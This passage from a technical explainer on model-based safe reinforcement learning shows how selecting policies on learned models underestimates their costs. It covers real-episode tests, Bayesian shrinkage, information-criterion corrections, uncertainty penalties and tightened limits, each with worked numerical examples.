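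In Ariq and Ahmad's experiments on the running and walking tasks, the intervals were valid but rarely decisive. They contained the true differences in 99.98% of running cases and 99.75% of walking cases. With two or four tests per comparison, RAVEL never certified a best policy. With eight, it certified one in 13.2% of running cases and in no walking cases. It abstained in all other cases.

This follows from the formula. With eight policies, up to eight tests per pair and δ = 5%, the margin after eight tests is 1.56·B, which is wider than the largest possible disagreement between the model and reality. At least 22 tests per pair are needed to bring the margin below B. Starting both policies from the same conditions, which was meant to cancel the errors they had in common, changed the standard deviation by less than 3% because the policies soon moved into different situations, where the model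 made different errors.

RAVEL can also name a favourite without certifying it. Ariq and Ahmad compared its choices with those of successive halving, a method that uses only real episodes, repeatedly dropping the worse half of the policies. The numbers show how far the chosen policy fell short of the best one, on a normalised scale:

| Real episodes | RAVEL, walking | Real episodes only, walking | RAVEL, running | Real episodes only, running |
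|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0688 | – | 0.0004 | – |
| 16 | 0.0322 | 0.0362 | 0.0031 | 0.0144 |
| 32 | 0.0189 | 0.0278 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 |
| 64 | 0.0183 | 0.0115 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

On the walking task, 16 real episodes cut the shortfall by about half. But with 64 episodes, successive halving without any model did better. On the running task, the model already ranked the policies almost perfectly, and a few noisy episodes made the choice slightly worse.

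A few real episodes are also a weak check for exploitation. When Ariq and Ahmad applied RAVEL to their frozen-model test, two or four real tests per comparison detected none of the cases where the model had reversed the true order. Eight tests detected two thirds of them on the running task but none on the walking task.

### How many real episodes a cost limit requires

RAVEL finds the best of several policies, but a cost limit requires an estimate of one policy's actual cost. The simplest approach is to freeze the policy, run it for n independent real episodes and average the costs. If the cost of an episode always lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

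C(π) ≤ (average observed cost) + M·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Take costs between 0 and 50, 200 episodes and δ = 5%. The margin is

50 × √(2.996/400) ≈ 4.3.

With a cost limit of 10, the engineer can therefore approve the policy only if its average observed cost is at most 5.7. Reducing the margin to 2 takes about 940 episodes, because halving the margin requires four times as many episodes.

This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it is often much wider than necessary. If the standard deviation of the costs is 5, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.58 with 200 episodes. But that approximation can fail badly when costs are rare and large. Suppose 1% of episodes end in an accident that has a cost of 50, and the rest have a cost of zero. The true mean cost is 0.5, but there is a 13% chance that a sample of 200 episodes contains no accidents. The normal approximation would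 then estimate the policy's cost as zero with a margin of zero, because the observed standard deviation is zero.

Knowing the structure of the costs can narrow the margin safely. If an episode can cost only 0 or 50, then 200 episodes without an accident imply, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is at most 1.5% and the expected cost at most about 0.74. Hoeffding's bound on the expected cost is 4.3 for the same data.

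A learned model can sometimes reduce the number of real episodes needed. As in RAVEL, the engineer can start from the in-model cost and add the average difference between real and predicted costs in matched episodes. Suppose the real and predicted costs have the same variance and a correlation of r. The variance of their difference is then 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real costs, so the model helps only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.9, a fifth as many episodes give the same standard error. With Hoeffding's inequality, however, the correction quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same margin, because the difference can lie anywhere between −50 and 50, twice the range of the real cost.

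The model is more useful for deciding which policy to test. Suppose an engineer has 2,000 real episodes and ten candidate policies. Testing each candidate 200 times and allowing for ten comparisons gives a margin of about 5.8 for every policy. If the engineer instead uses learned models to choose one candidate and tests it on all 2,000 episodes, the margin is about 1.4. The final bound holds even if the models' cost estimates are badly biased, because it comes only from the real episodes. Biased estimates may lead the engineer to choose a poor policy, but the real test will probably reject it. If the engineer then retrains the policy, testing it again requires either fresh episodes or a correction for repeated testing.

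These bounds cover only the conditions the engineer tested, so two hundred episodes on a dry floor provide no guarantee for a wet one. The recorded cost must also measure what the designer wants to limit. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the benchmark's automatic check scored real conversations by the final state of the database. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the human participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful.

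## Can the bias be corrected or bounded without holding anything out?

Data splitting and real trials both use up data that could have gone into a better policy. Other methods train the policy on the whole log and then adjust the cost estimate or the limit. Bayesian averaging and analytic corrections aim to make the estimate right on average, while penalised costs and tightened limits aim to keep the true cost within the limit with high probability. These methods all rely on assumptions about the model's errors instead of held-out evidence, and it is often impossible to tell from the log alone when those assumptions are wrong.

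### Shrinking estimates towards the average

An unusually low cost estimate is probably an underestimate, so an engineer who knows roughly how much the policies' true costs differ can move it back towards the average. Smith and Winkler proposed doing this with Bayes' rule. The engineer starts with a probability distribution for the true costs before seeing any data, called the *prior*, and a distribution for the errors of the estimates. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed estimates to give a *posterior* distribution for the true costs. The engineer ranks the policies by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

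When everything is normal, the posterior mean has a simple formula, which Stanford's *STATS 50 Regression to the mean* gives for athletes' success rates. Suppose the true costs of different policies have mean μ and variance τ², and the estimates have independent errors with variance σ². Then

E[C(π) | Ĉ(π)] = w·Ĉ(π) + (1 − w)·μ,  where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the estimates are very noisy, w is close to 0 and the formula moves each estimate almost all the way to the average. If they are precise, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

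Suppose the true overheating rates of 100 reactor policies average 12 batches per hundred with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate then averages 8.45. Since w is 0.5, the formula moves that estimate halfway back to 12, giving 10.23, which is the average true overheating rate of the chosen policy. If the limit were 10, the policy would pass on its raw estimate but fail on the corrected one.

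If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option looks best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins with labels that estimate their contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest reads 60, but those nine boxes each contain 45 coins. Someone who shrinks the noisy labels strongly enough picks the box with 50.

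### Why the posterior cost carries no expected disappointment

Let D be all the data, and let C̄(π) = E[C(π) | D] be the posterior expected cost of a policy. Suppose the engineer chooses π̂ by any rule that uses only D. Then

E[C(π̂) − C̄(π̂)] = E[ E[C(π̂) | D] − C̄(π̂) ] = E[ C̄(π̂) − C̄(π̂) ] = 0.

The first step averages over the true costs for a given dataset and then over datasets. Once D is known, π̂ is a fixed policy, so its average true cost is C̄(π̂) by definition. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof for an option chosen by its posterior mean, but the argument holds for any choice based on the data. So if an engineer picks the most rewarding policy with C̄(π) ≤ d, the true costs of policies chosen this way average at most d.

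The same post shows that ranking by posterior means leads to better decisions. If one rule picks the policy with the lowest posterior mean cost and another picks a different policy, the average difference in their true costs equals the average difference in their posterior mean costs, so the first rule has the lower true cost on average.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that selection makes unbiased estimates too low. The earlier proof fixes the true costs and averages over datasets, while the Bayesian proof averages over both datasets and true costs drawn from the prior. For a particular set of true costs, the posterior estimate can still be biased. If all 100 reactor policies really cost 14, the corrected estimate of the chosen one averages 11.75. When we average over the prior, overestimates for other sets of true costs cancel such underestimates.

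They cancel only if the prior and the error distribution are correct. Ben-Haim raises this objection and asks where the distributions should come from. A prior that is too wide leaves most of the bias in place, because it makes extreme estimates look plausible. If the engineer in the reactor example assumed a standard deviation of 3 between policies instead of 1, w would be 0.9 and the corrected estimate would be 8.81. That is 1.42 too low, compared with 1.77 for the raw estimate.

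A *hierarchical* prior, which Smith and Winkler also use, takes part of this information from the estimates. In the reactor example, the 100 estimates have a variance of about 2. If the engineer knows that the errors contribute a variance of 1, the remaining 1 must come from real differences between policies. But a hierarchical prior doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the model underestimates every cost by 3, the estimates average 9, and shrinking them towards that average gives the chosen policy an estimated cost of 7.23 when its true cost is 10.23.

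### From a posterior to a neural ensemble

In reinforcement learning, the prior has to cover whole environments, including their transition probabilities and costs. The engineer would draw many environments from the posterior, calculate the policy's cost in each and average the results. The same proof applies to this average.

In the shortcut example, suppose the engineer's prior has a mean collision rate of 0.2 and carries as much weight as ten earlier tries with two collisions. After five more tries without a collision, the posterior mean is 2/15, or 0.133. Ten trips then have an expected cost of 1.33, compared with 0 in the fitted model and 2 in reality. The estimate is still too low because this prior allows for large differences between shortcuts, while in the example they are all equally dangerous. If the prior had the same mean but the weight of 100 tries, the estimate would be 1.90.

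A large neural network has too many parameters for an exact posterior, so researchers often train an ensemble of networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), for example, starts each network from different random weights and trains it on the data in a different order. The differences between the networks then reflect the randomness of training, and need not match the range of environments compatible with the data, because nobody specified a prior over environments. The networks also share a log and an architecture, so they can all make the same mistake.

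Even with a perfect posterior, the prediction would be biased if the engineer trained the policy in only a few environments drawn from it, because the policy would fit the peculiarities of those few. In the catapult example, training on five planets sampled from exactly the right distribution gives a predicted height that is 0.4 metres too low on average. The engineer can fix this by evaluating the policy in fresh draws from the posterior, which require computation but no new data. With a neural ensemble, training more networks and evaluating the policy in those would remove only the part of the error that differs between networks.

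### Calculating the bias and adding it back

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) estimates the bias from the same data used to choose the decision. The method needs no prior. It applies when an analyst has n independent observations ξ₁, …, ξₙ and can calculate the loss any decision would have incurred under each of them. In portfolio selection, for instance, the analyst can work out how any portfolio would have performed on each past day.

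Let h(θ; ξ) be the cost of a decision with parameters θ under observation ξ, and let θ̂ be the parameters fitted to the data. The criterion is

(1/n) Σᵢ h(θ̂; ξᵢ) − (1/n²) Σᵢ ∇h(θ̂; ξᵢ)·IF(ξᵢ).

The left-hand term is the average cost on the data. In the correction, ∇h is the gradient of the cost with respect to θ, and IF is the *influence function*, which measures how strongly an observation pulls the fitted parameters towards itself. Each observation has a weight of 1/n, so it moves θ̂ by about IF(ξᵢ)/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient gives the change in the decision's cost on that observation. The change is usually a reduction that will not recur on new data, so the criterion adds it back.

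In the catapult example, let ξ be a planet's best setting, so that the height is (θ − ξ)² and θ̂ is the average of the sampled optima. The gradient is 2(θ̂ − ξᵢ), the influence function is ξᵢ − θ̂, and the correction works out as 2/n times the average height in the sample. With ten sampled planets, the different methods give these averages:

| Method | Average estimate (metres) | Optimisations needed |
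|---|---|---|
| Average on the training sample | 0.900 | 1 |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 1.080 | 1 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 1.125 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.111 | 10 |
| True cost of the chosen setting | 1.100 | – |

Five-fold cross-validation is too pessimistic because it evaluates settings fitted to eight planets instead of ten. Leave-one-out cross-validation nearly removes this problem by fitting to all but one planet each time, but it requires one optimisation per planet.

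Iyengar and colleagues found the same pattern with a portfolio of 40 assets and 100 observations. They varied a setting that controls how cautious the portfolio is and estimated the resulting cost. The average on the training data underestimated the true cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, while the criterion followed it closely enough to identify the best setting. Leave-one-out cross-validation was about as accurate as the criterion but took much more computation.

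The method generalises Akaike's criterion, which statisticians use to choose between probability models. Suppose the cost is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a model fits the data, and the true distribution belongs to the model family. The correction then simplifies to q/n, where q is the number of fitted parameters. Multiplying the corrected cost by 2n gives Akaike's formula, −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2q.

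The size of the bias depends on how far a single observation moves the parameters, how sensitive the cost is to them, and whether each observation moves them in the direction that lowers its own cost. In a two-asset example, Iyengar and colleagues found a smaller bias when they fitted a distribution to the returns and then optimised the portfolio than when they fitted the portfolio directly. Fitting the distribution moved the parameters in directions less closely aligned with the portfolio's cost. But the assumed distribution was wrong, so the resulting portfolio was worse.

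The correction removes the part of the bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and adds little noise. The proof assumes that the cost varies smoothly with the parameters, that the optimiser gets very close to an optimum, and that the sample is large. In a small sample, the correction can be zero even when the bias is large. If the catapult's optimiser has sampled only one planet, it predicts a height of zero. The correction is a multiple of that height, so it is zero too, although the true average height is 2 metres.

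### What a sequential model would require

The criterion starts from the average cost of the chosen decision under real observations. A log contains no such costs for a new policy, so the engineer would have to start from the in-model cost Ĉ(π̂).

Iyengar and colleagues have a version for this case, which takes the expected cost in a fitted probability model and corrects it for uncertainty in the model's parameters. But it works only if the model family contains the true distribution. Otherwise, it estimates what the decision would cost if the best-fitting member of the family were true. They therefore use the difference between the ordinary criterion and this version to estimate how much the wrong model family distorts the cost. In reinforcement learning, however, the engineer cannot calculate the ordinary criterion.

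The influence function would also have to measure how each logged trajectory affects the model's parameters and, through them, the trained policy and its cost. For a neural network, this involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Numerical methods can approximate the result without building the matrix, but the theory still requires training to end very close to an optimum, and neural network training often doesn't.

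Discrete choices cause another difficulty, because they can make the policy jump instead of shifting slightly. In the shortcut example, one extra collision can make the optimiser switch to a different shortcut. The same happens in constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states. These can be written as linear programs over occupancies, whose solutions jump from one corner of the allowed region to another. Iyengar and colleagues extend their method to linear programs by smoothing the objective, but they assume that the constraints are known exactly. In a learned model, the constraints include estimated transition probabilities, so their result could cover unknown costs but does not cover unknown transitions.

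### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) makes the model pessimistic during training by adding a penalty to the cost of each step, based on how uncertain the model is there. The optimiser must keep the total penalised cost within the limit, and this discourages policies that enter situations where the model is uncertain.

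Their guarantee comes from a second form of the simulation identity. Instead of the real occupancy, this form uses the occupancy inside the model, ρ̂_π, which the engineer can measure in rollouts. Suppose that the cost c(s, a) of each step is known and only the transitions are uncertain. Let u(s, a) be at least as large as the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let β be at least as large as any true continuation cost. Then

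C(π) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ ρ̂_π(s, a)·[ c(s, a) + γβ·u(s, a) ].

A policy whose right-hand side is at most d therefore meets the limit in reality, provided u is large enough for every state and action. The bound then holds for all policies at once, so the optimiser cannot invalidate it by searching harder.

In the corridor example, the model omits a 0.5% chance of a wheel slip, so u = 0.005 is large enough. With β = 100 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.495 per step and the bound is 49.5, which is above the true cost of 33.1.

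For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues show how to calculate a valid u from the data. Up to constants, it is √(S·ln(SA/δ)/n(s, a)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of times action a was recorded in state s, and δ is the allowed probability of error. This penalty is often too large to use. If u were 0.01 everywhere in the corridor example, the total penalty alone would be 99 and the highest possible cost is 100, so almost any useful limit would rule out every policy.

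### Tuning the penalty with real episodes

In practice, Ma and colleagues therefore replace the theoretical penalty with k·u, where u is now only a rough measure of uncertainty and k is an adjustable scale. For models based on physical measurements, u is the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. For models based on images, it is the disagreement between several networks' predictions. After each real episode, the algorithm updates the scale:

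k ← max(0, k + α·(observed cost − d)).

Suppose α = 0.1, the limit is 10 and k is currently 1. An episode with a cost of 14 raises k to 1.4, and a following episode with a cost of 8 lowers it to 1.2. If k settles at a positive value, the average real cost must be close to the limit, though some episodes will still exceed it.

Ma and colleagues first tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, using the count-based penalty k/√n(s, a). It earned close to the best possible reward, and none of its policies violated the cost limit. Versions with a fixed k earned less and had more violations. Their average cost was within the limit from the second round of training, but violations kept accumulating because the same k was too small in some worlds and too large in others.

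They then compared it with two algorithms that learn without a model, on a running robot with a speed limit and a racing car that must not skid. An episode counts as a violation if its real cost exceeds the limit:

| Task and cost limit | Algorithm | Real episodes | Cost at the end of training | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 152 | Adaptive penalty | 100 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
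| Running, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 150.7 | 108.0 |
| Running, 152 | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 160.2 | 202.8 |
| Racing, 0 | Adaptive penalty | 200 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| Racing, 0 | PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | 0.3 | 101.3 |
| Racing, 0 | FOCOPS | 200 | 3.9 | 172.0 |

On the running task, the penalised method had far fewer violations, partly because it learned from far fewer real episodes. The other algorithms had no violations in their first 100 episodes either, but only because the robot had not yet learned to run. On the racing task, the penalised method broke the limit in almost half of its episodes and was still slightly above it at the end. PPO-Lagrangian had a similar cost, but its car had not learned to drive.

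In tests with the penalty's scale k fixed, policies often broke the limit when there was no penalty or k was 0.1, while k = 10 often prevented the algorithm from learning the task at all. The method finds a suitable k by running real episodes, some of them unsafe, so an engineer who has only a log has to choose k some other way.

### Optimisation against the penalty

A penalty changes which errors the optimiser can exploit. Consider three policies with a true cost of 12 and a limit of 10:

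| Policy | In-model cost | Underestimate | Penalty | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

An optimiser that minimises the in-model cost picks B, whose in-model cost is 4 below its true cost. With the penalty added, it picks C, whose penalised cost is within the limit but 2.5 below its true cost. The penalties are large enough on average, but the optimiser picks the one policy whose penalty is too small.

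This is a general tendency, because the earlier argument for fixed errors applies to any score that an optimiser minimises, including a penalised cost. A policy's uncovered error is its underestimate minus its penalty. The policy with the lowest penalised cost has at least as large an uncovered error as every policy that is really as safe or safer. The optimiser therefore favours places where the model is wrong and the uncertainty measure is low.

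In the corridor, suppose the log contains no slips, so every network in an ensemble predicts none. Because the networks agree perfectly, the penalty is zero however large its multiplier k is. Real collisions would make the algorithm raise k, which lowers the estimated value of other routes but not of the dangerous one. A penalty based on counts fails if the model has no input for speed. Fast trips may be common in the log and so have a small penalty, but their predicted collision rate is still wrong.

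Zanger and colleagues limit the average disagreement between networks instead of adding it to the cost. When the disagreement is too high, their algorithm mixes more real data into training. They describe the disagreement as a substitute for the true model error, which they cannot observe, so this method also misses errors when all the networks make the same wrong prediction.

Recent work on learning from logs tries to add information that the ensemble lacks. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study logs with at most 100 unsafe transitions and often none. They give a large language model a written description of the safety rule and ask it to write a deliberately strict cost function, which must classify as unsafe every recorded unsafe state and a chosen share of the safe ones. Their algorithm then runs rollouts in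 an ensemble of learned models to find states from which an accident is unavoidable, assuming the worst next state that any model predicts.

This method gives a guarantee if the true dynamics are always among the ensemble's predictions, but Xue and colleagues say this condition is rarely met. Their weaker guarantee gets worse as the model error and the number of steps before an accident increase. The strict cost function helps because it marks states close to an accident as already unsafe, so the model has to predict fewer steps ahead. They report that combining their method with existing algorithms greatly reduced violations on simulated tasks. The written rule can cover dangers that never appear in the log, but it cannot correct a model that wrongly predicts the robot will stay away from them.

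Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, work on the model instead of the penalty. They train it against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest difference between its value in the model and in reality:

minimise over models  max over policies |V_real(π) − V_model(π)|.

Dann and colleagues prove that the adversary's search for model errors is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is a measure of the model's one-step error. In experiments on simple control tasks, training the model against this adversary reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the policies. This directly addresses the optimizer's curse, because the model is trained against the kind of search that will later exploit it. But the method requires new real data from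 where the adversary finds errors, which an engineer with a fixed log cannot collect.

### Planning with a stricter limit

The simplest precaution is to train the policy against a limit of d − Δ instead of d. This is equivalent to adding the same penalty Δ to every policy's total cost. It requires no measure of uncertainty for individual states, but it does not steer the optimiser away from places where the model is least reliable.

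In the earlier example, where the robot's true cost equals its speed, an optimiser that used the full limit violated it for half of all datasets. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 1.64 makes the robot drive 1.64 slower and reduces violations to 5% of datasets. If the error comes only from sampling, four times as much data halves the required margin.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data this approach needs in problems with finitely many states and actions. They draw the same number of samples for every state and action, fit a model and solve the constrained problem in it with an adjusted limit. They consider two goals. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy may exceed the true limit by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it must meet the limit exactly. In both cases its reward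 must be within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total numbers of samples are

- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

Here ζ is the *Slater constant*, the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit. Relaxed feasibility requires no more data than the same problem without a constraint. Strict feasibility requires more, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can achieve it with substantially less data than theirs.

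The reason is that a margin lowers the reward. Suppose the best policy within a cost limit of 10 has a reward of 100, while the safest policy has a cost of 2 and a reward of 40, so ζ = 8. To create a margin of 1, the engineer can use the safest policy in one run out of eight. The average cost then falls from 10 to 9, and the average reward from 100 to 92.5. If the safest policy had a cost of 9, ζ would be 1, and the same margin would require using that policy in every run, lowering the reward by 60. No policy could satisfy a margin larger than ζ.

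In general, this mixing loses at most Δ/ζ times the range of possible total reward, which is 1/(1 − γ) if the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. To keep the loss below ε, the margin Δ can be at most εζ(1 − γ). The margin also has to cover the model's error, so replacing ε in the relaxed formula with εζ(1 − γ) gives the strict formula. With γ = 0.99, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as much data as relaxed feasibility if ζ = 10, and about 10,000 times as much if ζ = 1.

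*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) extends the analysis to long-run average costs between 0 and 1 per step, and tightens the limit by an explicit margin of εζ/32. If ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.2, the margin is only about 0.0003, so the model has to be very accurate. With these values, strict feasibility takes 1/ζ² = 25 times as much data as relaxed feasibility. For relaxed feasibility, the paper loosens the limit by ε/4 instead.

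Both proofs must account for selection, because the policy depends on the same samples as the model. The algorithm only uses values of the weight λ from a finite grid, and each value leads to one policy. The proofs show that the model is accurate for all of these policies at once, which is easier than proving uniform convergence over the whole policy class.

Like the uniform guarantees, these proofs require data on every state and action and a model that can represent the true transitions. The formulas therefore cannot set the margin for a neural model trained on a log from careful operators. The guarantee also applies to a mixture of policies, one of which the system picks at random at the start of each run. As with cross-fitting, the average cost can be within the limit even though some of the policies exceed it.

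### Right on average or rarely exceeded

A corrected estimate and an upper bound answer different questions, even when they come from the same data. A corrected estimate C̃ should satisfy

E[C̃(π̂)] = E[C(π̂)],

so that overestimates and underestimates cancel. An upper bound U should satisfy

P( C(π̂) > U(π̂) ) ≤ δ,

which says nothing about how far above the true cost it usually lies.

If 100 policies all have a true cost of 12 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, adding 2.51 to the lowest estimate makes it right on average. The true cost still exceeds this corrected estimate 45% of the time. An upper bound that the true cost exceeds only 5% of the time requires adding 3.28 instead.

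A full posterior distribution can provide both a corrected estimate and a bound. In the earlier Bayesian example, the chosen policy had a posterior mean of 10.23 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a 95% upper bound of 11.39. To have at most a 5% chance of exceeding a limit of 10, a policy would need a posterior mean of 8.84 or lower. The bound remains valid after selection for the same reason the posterior mean does, provided that the prior and the error distribution are right.

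The Optimizer's Information Criterion gives a corrected estimate, not an upper bound, so an engineer who compares it with the limit d may approve many policies that are slightly over. A penalised cost is an upper bound if the penalty covers the model's error in every state the policy visits. If the penalty's scale is chosen by trial and error, the penalised cost is neither a bound nor correct on average.

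Whether to use a corrected estimate or an upper bound depends on the decision. A company that insures 200 robots running different policies needs corrected estimates, because independent errors largely cancel in the total, while adding up 200 upper bounds would greatly exaggerate the expected damage. An engineer who certifies a single policy against a cost limit needs the upper bound, because there are no other errors to offset an underestimate.
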